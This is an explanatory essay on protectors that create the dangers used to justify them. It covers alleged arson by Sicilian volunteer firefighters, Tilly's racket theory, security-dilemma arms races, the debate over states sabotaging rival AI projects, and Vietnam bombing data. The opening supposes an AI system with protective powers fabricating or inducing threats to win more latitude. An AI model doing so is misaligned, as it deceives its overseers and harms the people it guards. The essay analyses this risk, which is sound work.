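# Protective actions that create the threats used to justify them

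## What does it mean for a guardian to create the threats it guards against?

A guardian is any person, body or AI system that has the job of preventing harm and holds powers for that purpose. States, police forces and fire crews are guardians, and so is a program that watches a computer network for intruders. A guardian's latitude is how much it may do, including its budget, the force it may use, the surveillance it may carry out and the side effects others will tolerate. Latitude usually grows with the danger, and this is sensible, since a town with more fires needs to pay for more fire engines. But the guardian is often also the party that reports the danger, and its actions can add to the danger. When both are true, a guardian's protective work can help create the danger that it then reports as a reason for more protective work.

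The pattern occurs in arms races and police stings, and people who work on AI safety have begun to ask whether an AI system with protective powers could repeat it. A minor criminal investigation in Sicily has most of the pattern's elements.

### The firefighters of Santa Croce Camerina

On 7 August 2017 police in Ragusa, in south-east Sicily, announced an investigation into fifteen volunteer firefighters from the station at Santa Croce Camerina. The fullest account of the allegations is Polizia di Stato's *Operazione "Efesto"*. Dozens of volunteers served at the station in four shifts, and all fifteen suspects belonged to shift "D". They were paid only when they went out on a call, at around 10 euros an hour according to ANSA's *Volunteer firefighters accused of arson (2)* (2017). Shift D went out 120 times, compared with 40 for another squad.

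The police described three methods. Members of the shift allegedly rang the emergency number themselves and reported incidents that had not happened. They allegedly coached relatives and friends to do the same. Some of these calls were about stray animals, which was useful because an animal can wander off before anyone arrives and the crew did not have to account for any water. They also allegedly set fire to rubbish bins and open land, usually with fireworks. Bigger fires took longer to put out, and nobody could control them once the wind spread them. The scheme needed no accomplice in the control room, because the dispatchers always sent the nearest available crew.

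The provincial fire command noticed oddities in the shift's call-out sheets and went to the police in May 2015. A shorter notice of the same day, Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, traces the suspicion to payment records. Detectives then found the suspects' own mobile numbers in the emergency call logs, along with phone numbers that appeared under different callers' names. They put GPS trackers on the fire engines and the suspects' cars, which placed the squad leader's car where fires began, a few minutes before the calls came in. According to the police, almost all the suspects admitted their part under questioning.

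That is the police's version. The prosecutor wanted restrictive measures against all fifteen men. The judge thought there was serious evidence against all of them but ordered house arrest only for the leader, because the alleged offences dated from 2013 to 2015 and only he still seemed dangerous. Beswick, in *Italian firefighters arrested on suspicion of arson*, reported fifteen arrests, but the police recorded one. No report of a conviction or an acquittal has come to light, so these remain allegations, though unusually detailed ones. The station survived, and Quotidiano di Ragusa later reported that 22 new volunteers had joined it after what the paper called a difficult period in 2017.

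### What could lie behind 120 call-outs

Suppose a clerk in the control room had seen only the two numbers, 120 and 40. Several different things could have caused the gap between them.

Bad luck was a possible but weak explanation for the gap between Shift D and the other shifts. Land in Sicily is dry in summer, and fires start there for many reasons unrelated to the fire service. Such fires are a pre-existing threat, meaning a danger that would be present without the guardian's intervention. But the shifts worked from one station, and there was no reason for the countryside to burn three times as often on one squad's days. With smaller numbers, bad luck would be quite hard to rule out.

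Shift D might also have looked harder for fires. A crew that spent its afternoons driving round the lanes and logging every smouldering verge would record more fires than a crew that waited by the phone, even if no more fires had started. A detection effect is a rise in recorded threats caused by more searching rather than by a rise in actual threats. Nobody has suggested that this happened at Santa Croce, but a diligent crew whose record looked suspicious would want the clerk to consider it.

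The stray animals are a fabricated threat, a reported danger that does not exist. The burning bins are an induced threat, a real danger that would not exist without the guardian's intervention.

False calls and arson are very different problems for anyone overseeing a guardian, though a prosecutor may be able to treat both as fraud (all fifteen men were under investigation for fraud, only some for arson). An inspector can expose a false call by going to the scene and finding no fire. An induced fire is real, so every check on whether the danger exists will come back positive, and the crew will look brave as well as honest. Investigators needed the GPS trackers, which gave evidence about where the fire came from, to connect the squad leader with it. An induced fire can also kill someone, whereas a false call wastes money and sends a fire engine to the wrong place.

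If shift D would normally have had about 40 call-outs, then about 80 of its 120 were extra. The police did not publish how many of those were false calls and how many were fires, so the number of induced threats is unknown even in this well-documented case.

### Compared with what?

An induced threat is defined by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the guardian had held back and everything else had been the same. The comparison is easy when a firefighter sets a bin alight, because there would otherwise have been no fire, but other cases need more care.

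A claim that a guardian induced a threat is incomplete unless it specifies the period being considered. If a crew burns a dry field on Monday that a careless farmer would have burned on Friday anyway, the crew induced a fire that Monday, but over the whole summer it changed only the date of the fire. A single incident can also be partly pre-existing and partly induced. If a clumsy intervention doubles the size of a fire that was already burning, only the added part is induced.

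We must also choose whether to imagine shift D without its alleged arson or Santa Croce without any fire service. With no fire service, there would have been no firefighters to light bins, but accidental fires would have spread further, and the town would very likely have been worse off. Whether an action created a threat is a separate question from whether the guardian is worth having, and people who argue about guardians often confuse them.

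No one can observe what would have happened if the guardian had held back. People can only estimate it from a substitute, such as the record of similar crews.

None of this depends on what the guardian wanted. A few days after the Ragusa announcement, Bassi (2017) reported in *Pompiere piromane per noia* on a young firefighter at Palestro, near Pavia in northern Italy, who admitted lighting bins and then rushing to put them out. He said he was bored because nothing ever happened there, and that he had seen it done on television. The danger to the neighbours was the same as if he had done it for 10 euros an hour. The Local reported on a firefighter arson case that reached a verdict, in which a youth court in Ahrensburg, in northern Germany, sentenced four volunteer firefighters over a series of fires in hay bales and stores. The ringleader received an eighteen-month suspended sentence for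 arson and incitement, and the other three, who had confessed to abetting, received fines.

A crew can also induce a fire without any bad motive. If firefighters burn a strip of scrub to stop a blaze and the wind carries their fire over the road, the houses on the far side face an induced threat. A police sting can likewise induce a threat even if the officers sincerely believe that their target was dangerous all along.

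Intent matters a great deal for blame, and also for the remedy. Paying the Ragusa volunteers a flat fee would have removed their alleged motive, but it would have done nothing about Palestro or a change in the wind. A count of induced threats should include all of these cases regardless of intent, and an overseer who looks only for bad motives will miss every threat that a sincere guardian creates.

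### The protection racket

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) built a theory of the state on the suspicion that protectors create the threats they guard against. He started from a double meaning in the word "protection". It can bring to mind a sturdy roof or a good insurance policy, or a local strongman who collects money from shopkeepers to spare them damage that he would otherwise do himself. Tilly argued that the image people have in mind depends mainly on whether they think the threat is real and whether they think it comes from outside.

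Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who "creates a threat and then charges for its reduction". A protector is legitimate if he supplies a shield that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. Tilly applies this definition to governments, which he says commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war. In his view, a government is running a racket to the extent that the dangers it protects its citizens from are imaginary or result from its own activities.

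The two tests fit the distinctions above fairly well. A threat that is not real is fabricated, one that is real but not external is induced, and one that is both real and external is pre-existing. Detection effects fall outside this scheme because the threats are real and external, and only the increase is misleading. The phrase about consequences of its own activities includes no condition about intent, so a government could meet Tilly's standard for racketeering even if everyone in it believed in the mission.

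Tilly acknowledged that his essay argued by analogy and brought "no evidence worthy of the name", so it should not count as proof that governments generally manufacture wars. He also acknowledged that the two kinds of protection differ in degree, since the neighbourhood mobster may really be a brothel's best guarantee against trouble from the police.

Tilly's essay is more specific about who stands to gain, drawing on the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose. Lane called the extra 25 million tribute. If the citizens truly owned the government, its managers would try to keep both costs and tribute low. A self-interested monarch would seek the largest tribute. Managers who owned the government would want high costs as well, because the costs include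 their own wages. Shift D looks most like this last arrangement, since its fifteen men's income was part of the cost of fire protection and a national ministry paid the bill. Lane's analysis shows who would have a reason to invent an enemy or light a fire, but it does not depend on anyone doing so.

### How the loop runs

In the simplest version of the loop, the guardian reports a threat, and whoever oversees the guardian gives it freedom to act. The guardian uses that freedom to intervene, and the intervention leads to new threats, which go into the next report.

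At Santa Croce, a call to the emergency number sent the volunteer firefighters out on hourly pay. That pay, rather than the firefighting itself, allegedly gave them a reason to light more fires. In Adnkronos' *Incendi* (2017), Antonio Brizzi, who led the firefighters' union Conapo, complained that volunteers on 10 euros an hour earn more when call-outs increase. He called the arrangement absurd and said the union had been denouncing it for years. The arrangement also attracted other volunteers. In The Irish Times' *Sicily firefighters suspected of starting fires to get work*, Antonino Ciavola, a Ragusa police official, said that other volunteers grumbled about the busy squad and that some wanted to join it.

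A very simple model shows when such a loop stays small and when it runs away. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers:

next threat = b + k(c − r) × current threat

Here b is the pre-existing threat that arises in each period whatever the guardian does, and k is the latitude the guardian gets for each unit of threat. Each unit of intervention creates c units of threat and removes r. For simplicity, we assume the guardian reports accurately and uses all the latitude it gets. The loop gain, k(c − r), is the change in the next period's threat caused by the guardian's response to one unit reported now. If the gain is between −1 and 1, the threat settles at b/(1 − gain).

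Set b = 10 and k = 1. With no guardian at all the level would be 10 in every period.

| c | r | Loop gain | Threat settles at | Created per period | Removed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | about 8.3 | 2.5 | about 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | never settles | keeps growing | keeps growing |

In the top row, the threat rises from 10 to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and levels off at 20, so the guardian has doubled it. Someone who arrived late and saw a stable threat of 20, with the guardian removing 2 units every period, might well conclude that the threat would be worse without the guardian.

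In the middle row, the guardian creates 2.5 units of danger in every period, and an investigator could document every one of them. The public is still safer with the guardian than without it, at 8.3 against 10. If the guardian stopped creating threats, with c at zero and r still at 0.5, the level would fall to about 6.7. Proof that a guardian induces threats is therefore a good reason to change what it does, but not yet a reason to abolish it. Nor does a falling total show that the guardian creates no threats.

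In the bottom row the threat rises from 10 to 21, 33 and 46, by a larger step each time. With any gain of 1 or more, the threat never levels off. At exactly 1, it rises by 10 every period. Real loops do stop eventually, because the money runs out, there is nothing left to burn, or somebody in the fire command looks at the call-out sheets.

How much latitude the overseer grants matters as much as how the guardian behaves. If k is doubled for the guardian in the top row, so that each unit of threat brings twice the latitude, the gain rises to 1 and the threat grows without limit, even though the guardian's habits have not changed. Doubling k for the guardian in the middle row lowers the threat to about 7.1. More latitude increases the threat when c is larger than r and reduces it when c is smaller, so an overseer who does not know which is larger cannot know whether to loosen or tighten the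 rules.

False reports have the same effect as a larger k. If the guardian in the top row invents one threat for every real one, it gets twice the latitude for the same real danger, and a loop that would have settled at 20 grows without limit. In that case, false alarms not only waste money but also induce new threats.

The values of c and r are hard to learn from the outside. In a place with 10 units of pre-existing threat, the guardian in the top row produces a steady level of 20. The level would also be 20 in a place with 20 units of pre-existing threat if its guardian removed exactly as much as it created, or did nothing. The totals would match in every period, so an observer couldn't use them to tell the two places apart.

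## How can purely defensive measures turn another party into an enemy?

A state that buys weapons only for defence can frighten a neighbour into buying weapons too. The neighbour's weapons are then a real danger to the first state, so the leaders who provoked the purchase will probably think they were right to arm. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, a situation in which steps that make one party safer make others less safe.

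The political scientist John Herz wrote about the security dilemma in a 1950 article, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described it in 1951. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) credit both men with introducing the idea, and Butterfield with the argument that no leader can ever know what is in another leader's mind. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out two rival models of hostility between states in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild.

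Jervis contrasted states with households. A family can put bars on its windows and only burglars need worry. States have no police to call, and much of what protects them can also hurt others. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany meant its fleet for use against Britain, but thought the British often overlooked their own fleet's power to seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

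### A spiral between two peaceful states

Suppose states A and B share a border and neither wants the other's land. A's generals point out that B might one day have a worse government, so A buys a hundred tanks as insurance.

B's generals can count A's new tanks, but they cannot see A's intentions. Tanks that could help stop an invasion could also carry one out, so B is less safe than before, whatever A intended. Even if B's leaders trust A's present government, they cannot control what the next one does with the tanks, so B buys a hundred and twenty of its own.

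A's leaders know that their own tanks are for defence, and they assume that B's leaders know it too. They therefore conclude that B had nothing to fear and must have bought its tanks to attack, so they order more. B's leaders, who are just as sure that their own tanks are for defence, interpret A's second order in the same way.

A party that takes defensive measures can make an enemy by wrongly assuming that the other side can see its good intentions. Jervis found an example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars and would-be burglars need fear. Anyone who reasons like this will take a Soviet protest as evidence of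 aggressive intent.

Leaders who don't understand the dilemma also tend to think that the only drawback of arms is their cost. When in doubt they buy more, without considering that this may make them less safe. The area they feel they must protect can also grow. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard for the sake of India. "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India," he said.

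B's hundred and twenty tanks are an induced threat, even though neither government lied or wished the other harm.

### When defence alarms the neighbours

Not every defensive purchase starts a spiral. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables.

One factor is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to defend one's own. When attacking is easier, waiting is dangerous, and even leaders who would much rather have peace have a reason to strike first. Jervis saw the same pressure on a police officer in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon. He thought this pressure could explain many shootings of innocent people, though he allowed that racism might also play a part.

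The other variable is whether people can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state can buy protection without alarming anybody, and a state that buys the other kind gives itself away. The two variables together produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look the same** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy what aggressors buy and have reasons to strike first | A milder dilemma: states can often be safe at the same time |
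| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; an aggressor's purchases give some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

Jervis thought most of history was closest to the top right box. He placed Europe before 1914 near the top left, although he admitted that no case fits that box completely and that his theory cannot easily explain how the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage in 1914. If the leaders had understood this, Jervis argued, they would have been in the bottom right, and in a crisis each army would have rushed to its own trenches. Leaders' beliefs about weapons can therefore put them in a worse situation than the weapons themselves would.

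Two nuclear powers deter each other because each can destroy the other's cities in reply to an attack. A state that could protect its cities could attack without fearing the reply, so its rival would have good reason to be alarmed by even a purely protective system. Some arms controllers therefore opposed missile defences around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they protect only the ability to retaliate. Jervis also preferred missiles on submarines to missiles on land. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's land-based missiles before launch, so each side had to watch how many the other had. Submarine missiles could not destroy the other side's submarines, so either side could build more of them without endangering the other's.

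### The game behind the spiral

Jervis used two standard games to describe the choice to arm. The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but who lose the stag if one man runs off after a rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Jervis only ranked the four outcomes by a state's preference. The numbers below are made up to match his ranking, and higher numbers are better for "us".

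| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side arms | 4 | 3 |
| Only we arm | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| Only they arm | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state does better by arming whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both arm and get 2 instead of 3. If they expect to keep playing indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible. The Stag Hunt is closer to the story of A and B, because both sides like mutual disarmament best and the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. Let P be the probability that the other side stays unarmed. Staying unarmed is worth 4P on average, and arming is worth 3P + 2(1 − P), or 2 + P. Staying unarmed is therefore better only if P is greater than 2/3. A state that thinks its neighbour will probably stay unarmed, with a probability of 60%, would still do better on average by arming.

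The threshold for P depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only unarmed side. If that outcome were worth −6 instead of 0, P would have to exceed 8/9. Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the dilemma more than anything else, and that states able to survive a surprise attack can therefore risk trusting each other more.

Planners may also leave the best outcome out of their calculations. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo described what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

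### How far an arms race runs

The games show why two states start to arm but not where they stop. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, dealt with that question in 1919 with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two sides' stocks of arms:

rate of change of x = py − mx + g

rate of change of y = qx − ny + h

Here p and q measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while m and n measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would lead each side to arm even if the other had no arms.

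Suppose that x rises by one unit and stays there. The second state will then add q/n units before cost stops it. If the first state responds to that increase, it will add (q/n) × (p/m) units. This product is the loop gain from the previous section, taken over a full round trip. The race settles only if that gain is below 1, which means pq < mn.

If m = n = 2 and g = h = 10, each side settles at 5 units when there is no fear (p = q = 0). With p = 3 and q = 1, pq is 3 and mn is 4, so the race is stable, but fear raises the arsenals to x = 50 and y = 30, ten and six times their levels without it. If q then rises to 2, pq becomes 6 and the arsenals grow without limit.

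Jervis argued that when defence has the advantage, state B can restore its safety by adding fewer weapons than state A added. A then needs to add fewer still, and the reactions fade.

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) lets states choose how much to arm, whereas Richardson's states react automatically. In each period, two equally matched states decide whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least R times as many weapons as the defender. If the states are patient enough and value conquest enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. Each then holds the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(R − 1). If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, they stop at one unit each. At 1.5 to one they stop at three, at 1.1 to one they stop at eleven, and the number grows without limit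 as the ratio approaches one to one. The race wastes money but ends in a stable peace. In a richer version of the model, where the chance of winning rises gradually with strength, the two states may instead fight immediately because they expect the build-up to cost more than it is worth.

### The same hostility with opposite remedies

Suppose B responds to A's tanks with its own tanks and a hostile speech. Under Jervis's spiral model, B is frightened, and A should reassure it. Under the deterrence model, B wants A's territory, and A should arm further and stand firm. A would expect B's hostility under either model.

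*Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992) lists the assumptions behind the deterrence model. The model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and has no doubt that the defender only wants to keep what it has. It also assumes that the adversary takes concessions as weakness and expects a defender who gives way on one issue to give way on others. Someone who accepts these assumptions will see reassurance as an invitation to attack, while someone who accepts the spiral model will see firmness as the cause of the hostility.

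States have done serious harm both by underestimating another state's hostility and by overestimating it. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the previous war. Jervis wrote that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but that it helped destroy Europe. He also thought that France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when it kept a large army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness.

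Glaser mainly criticised the two models for leaving out some kinds of adversary. Greed and insecurity are separate traits, and a state can have both. Such a state is hard to handle because it is tempted by an opponent's weakness but also frightened by threats. The natural answer is to buy forces that can stop an invasion but not carry one out. Glaser noted that a purely defensive strategy has most of the important features of a cooperative policy, even if a state adopts it without any agreement. But a state can use this strategy only where defence works reasonably well and looks different from attack.

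### What evidence could separate the two models

The size of the other side's arsenal is weak evidence of its motives. In Fearon's model of a state that wants only security facing a greedy one, the security-seeking state arms more on average because it needs to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to build a large army it could not use profitably.

The type of weapon is better evidence of a state's motives. Glaser distinguished offensive forces that a state needs for its own defence from those it could do without. Between the wars, France had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe and could do so only by attacking Germany, so a French offensive capability would have been weak evidence of greed. Unneeded offensive forces are stronger evidence, but a government may still have built them to trade away in arms talks or because of pressure at home.

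Assurances are easy to give, but Acharya and Ramsay showed that they may achieve little. In their model, neither country knows whether attack or defence has the advantage, and so whether it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt. Each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of which side has the advantage. The two countries never cooperate, even when both readings are very reassuring.

To see why, suppose there were a lowest reading at which a country would stay unarmed. A country with exactly that reading would see about an even chance that the other country's reading was lower, in which case the other country would arm. So the chance of the other country staying unarmed would be at most a half. With the Stag Hunt payoffs above, staying unarmed makes sense only if that chance is more than two-thirds, so the first country would arm too. The same argument rules out any other lowest reading.

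This proof depends on arming being the safer choice. It would fail if a country were willing to stay unarmed at worse than even odds that the other would too. It also requires leaders to follow long chains of reasoning about what others believe about their beliefs, which Acharya and Ramsay treat as a metaphor for deep suspicion. In the model, letting one country send messages beforehand doesn't change the result, as long as it has a finite number of messages to choose from. In earlier models with different kinds of uncertainty, talk could help.

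Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Acharya and Ramsay report that Andrew Kydd, in a 2005 book, modelled states that differ in what they want and found that trustworthy ones could often set themselves apart through such actions. For example, a state that gave up its anti-submarine weapons would lose little if it wanted only to deter attack, but a great deal if it hoped to disarm its rival. Inspections help for the same reason, and so does breaking a large bargain into small steps. If B responds to a small act of restraint with restraint, that supports the spiral model, and if B takes advantage of it, A has lost little.

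### Was there a real aggressor all along?

Critics can object that many supposed spirals involved a state that wanted to expand. Some historians argue that German leaders wanted to expand and deliberately provoked the First World War. If these historians are right, Germany's neighbours armed in response to a threat that already existed.

Glaser replied that proof of German ambition would show only that the war was not mainly an accident. To discredit the spiral model, a critic would also have to show that insecurity was not the reason the Germans wanted war. Glaser restated the underlying point, that states with compatible basic goals can still end up at war, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), where he called the dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. Jervis likewise thought it partly misleading to ask whether Germany fought for world power or to defend its position.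 Its leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so war looked like the best way to do either.

The reply is logically sound, but it makes the spiral model hard to refute, because almost any conqueror can claim to be insecure. A minister told Catherine the Great that "That which stops growing begins to rot". A state whose leaders believe this is insecure in a sense, but its neighbours could reassure it only by handing over land. Even if fear caused the aggression, it doesn't follow that gentler neighbours could have prevented it. Glaser himself warned that perhaps no policy could have prevented the war in 1914. We would need to know whether Germany would have been less aggressive if its neighbours had armed less, and we cannot learn that directly from the documents of 1914.

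### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states protect themselves by threatening each other's AI projects. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state close to building it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Rivals will see a threat to their survival either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project rather than wait. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

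Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the standoff can be stable because sabotage is much easier than protection. A rival could start with spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly attack cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the datacentres. Building a large datacentre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. If everyone knows this, nobody has much reason to race for dominance. They don't expect the standoff to remain stable on its own, so they also want states to agree on which actions count as serious escalation, place datacentres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest formal understandings not to fortify datacentres, for much the same reason that arms controllers opposed missile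 shields over cities.

Several critics thought that threatening to attack a rival's AI project would bring on the conflict the threat was meant to prevent. Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and a colleague at the American think tank RAND argued in 2025 that nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr has since repeated the argument in an essay that seems to date from early 2026. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could then prevent the strike. The threat may therefore not deter anyone from trying. It would seem to give a determined state a reason to work faster and more secretly, much as armies have a reason to move first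 when attack has the advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They argued that sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence about rivals would tempt states to strike early with or without a doctrine, and that agreed warnings and inspections would at least make the situation more orderly. They also thought the threat of sabotage could help even against a state that refused to stop, because it could push that state towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection.

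This is partly a dispute about what would happen without the doctrine. Rules about sabotage probably make the world safer if states would sabotage each other's projects anyway, but if most would not, announcing the threat could teach them to fear something they had hardly considered. Mazarr leans towards the second view. He reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden moment of defeat, and he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to arrive faster. They fear that a state whose AI systems took over AI research entirely could leave its rivals far behind, and they say states cannot base their security on the hope that this won't happen. No country has yet built a superintelligence, so evidence can't settle this part of the disagreement.

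Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. He argues that peace held then because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither could gain by attacking. MAIM, by contrast, makes the first strike official policy in his view. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation, but deny that this makes it unstable.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry to make it harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also at RAND, want a more resilient AI industry and better means of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Both plans look defensive, but both might run into the security dilemma. Mazarr wants the United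 States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and a rival could easily see that as an attempt to get ahead. Mazarr also argues that a datacentre that can survive sabotage gives rivals less reason to attempt it, but Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its project while refusing inspections and negotiations, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. If the state let inspectors in, they might be able to tell a protected civilian industry from a protected bid for dominance.

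## Do bombing and drone strikes increase the attacks they are meant to stop?

Bombing and drone strikes may kill some enemies and turn survivors into new ones, and we can't tell from records of strikes and attacks alone which effect is larger. Suppose insurgents attack bombed villages twice as often as other villages. The bombs may have angered the villagers, or the air force may have bombed the villages where insurgents were already strongest. The second possibility is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here the insurgents' earlier strength, affects both the bombing and the attacks and makes one seem to cause the other.

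The distortion can also make strikes look more effective than they are. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, give the example of militants who are reorganising and often on the move. They are easier for a drone to find and likely to attack less for a while. A strike on them would seem to have reduced attacks, even if attacks would have fallen anyway.

Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule, rather than the level of danger, determines where an intervention happens. The best one for bombing comes from Vietnam, where a computer's rounding of numbers to the nearest whole affected which places were bombed.

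### A grade for every hamlet

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System to track how secure hamlets, or small rural settlements, were from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south. At first, American district advisers used their own judgement to grade hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match conditions there, so the US hired a consulting firm to design a more objective measure. From July 1969, advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about security, politics and economic life in each hamlet, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade.

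Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the calculation from old data tapes and uncatalogued military papers. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with all five grades equally likely and updated the probabilities with each answer. An A was worth 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E. A group with a 51% chance of an A and a 49% chance of a B scored 4.51, which rounded up to 5, while a group with those chances swapped scored 4.49, which rounded down to 4. The computer then combined the 19 rounded numbers, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet, and it never printed or saved the decimals.

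A difference of 0.02 meant very little. The probabilities behind one of the groups came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied so widely that the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. But more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and hamlet security was one factor planners considered when they allocated missions in advance. The planners saw only a B or a C and could not tell how close the hamlet had come to the other grade.

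Dell and Querubin could therefore use a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. The two groups should otherwise be alike. Their sample covered about 12,200 hamlets between 1970 and 1972, each taken when its score first came close to a cut-off. In the following quarter, bombs or shells landed near homes in 28% of months on average, and scoring just below a cut-off raised that share by 5.4 percentage points.

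Several checks suggest that the grade itself caused this gap. Before the grading, hamlets on either side of a cut-off had suffered similar amounts of bombing, and Viet Cong attacks had been similar as far back as 1964. In 1969 the computer calculated grades but planners did not receive them, and a low grade that year had no effect on later bombing. Ground troops, naval attacks and development teams did not change at the cut-offs, so a lower grade most likely affected hamlets through bombing.

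### What happened in the bombed hamlets

To estimate the effect of bombing, Dell and Querubin used a hamlet's grade falling below a cut-off as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much of a treatment people receive and affects the outcome in no other way. Over the rest of the war, the share of months with bombing was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cut-off than in those just above it. Their published estimates imply that a village guerrilla squad was also about 4.5 points more common there. The estimated effect is roughly the second gap divided by the first, or about one extra point of guerrilla activity for each extra point of bombing. The average hamlet had bombing in 26% of months, so the estimated effect of average bombing, compared with none, is about 27 points.

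| Outcome | Average level | Estimated effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on officials, local forces or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
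| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The cut-offs moved bombing by only 4.4 points, and the figures in the table extrapolate to a change about six times as large. The margin of error for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points. If the estimate for the Viet Cong's political organisation held for every hamlet, almost none would have had an active organisation without bombing, which is hard to believe. The result for attacks, which bears most directly on this section's question, is one of the weaker ones and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

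The increase seems to include new insurgents. Village guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so regular units moving in from elsewhere cannot explain their spread. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that bombing one village made its neighbours safer. In this report's terms, the new squads were an induced threat that nobody on the American side intended.

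Dell and Querubin used other records to check whether advisers had over-reported Viet Cong activity in bombed places to justify the bombing. During the war, American units fought more often near heavily bombed hamlets, and villagers just below the cut-offs told Vietnamese interviewers that local officials were worse at keeping them safe. South Vietnamese staff kept collecting the hamlet data for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect did not differ detectably in that year.

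### How grades and bombing reinforced each other

According to Dell and Querubin, bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. The score fell because the answers that recorded the worsening security were also used to calculate it.

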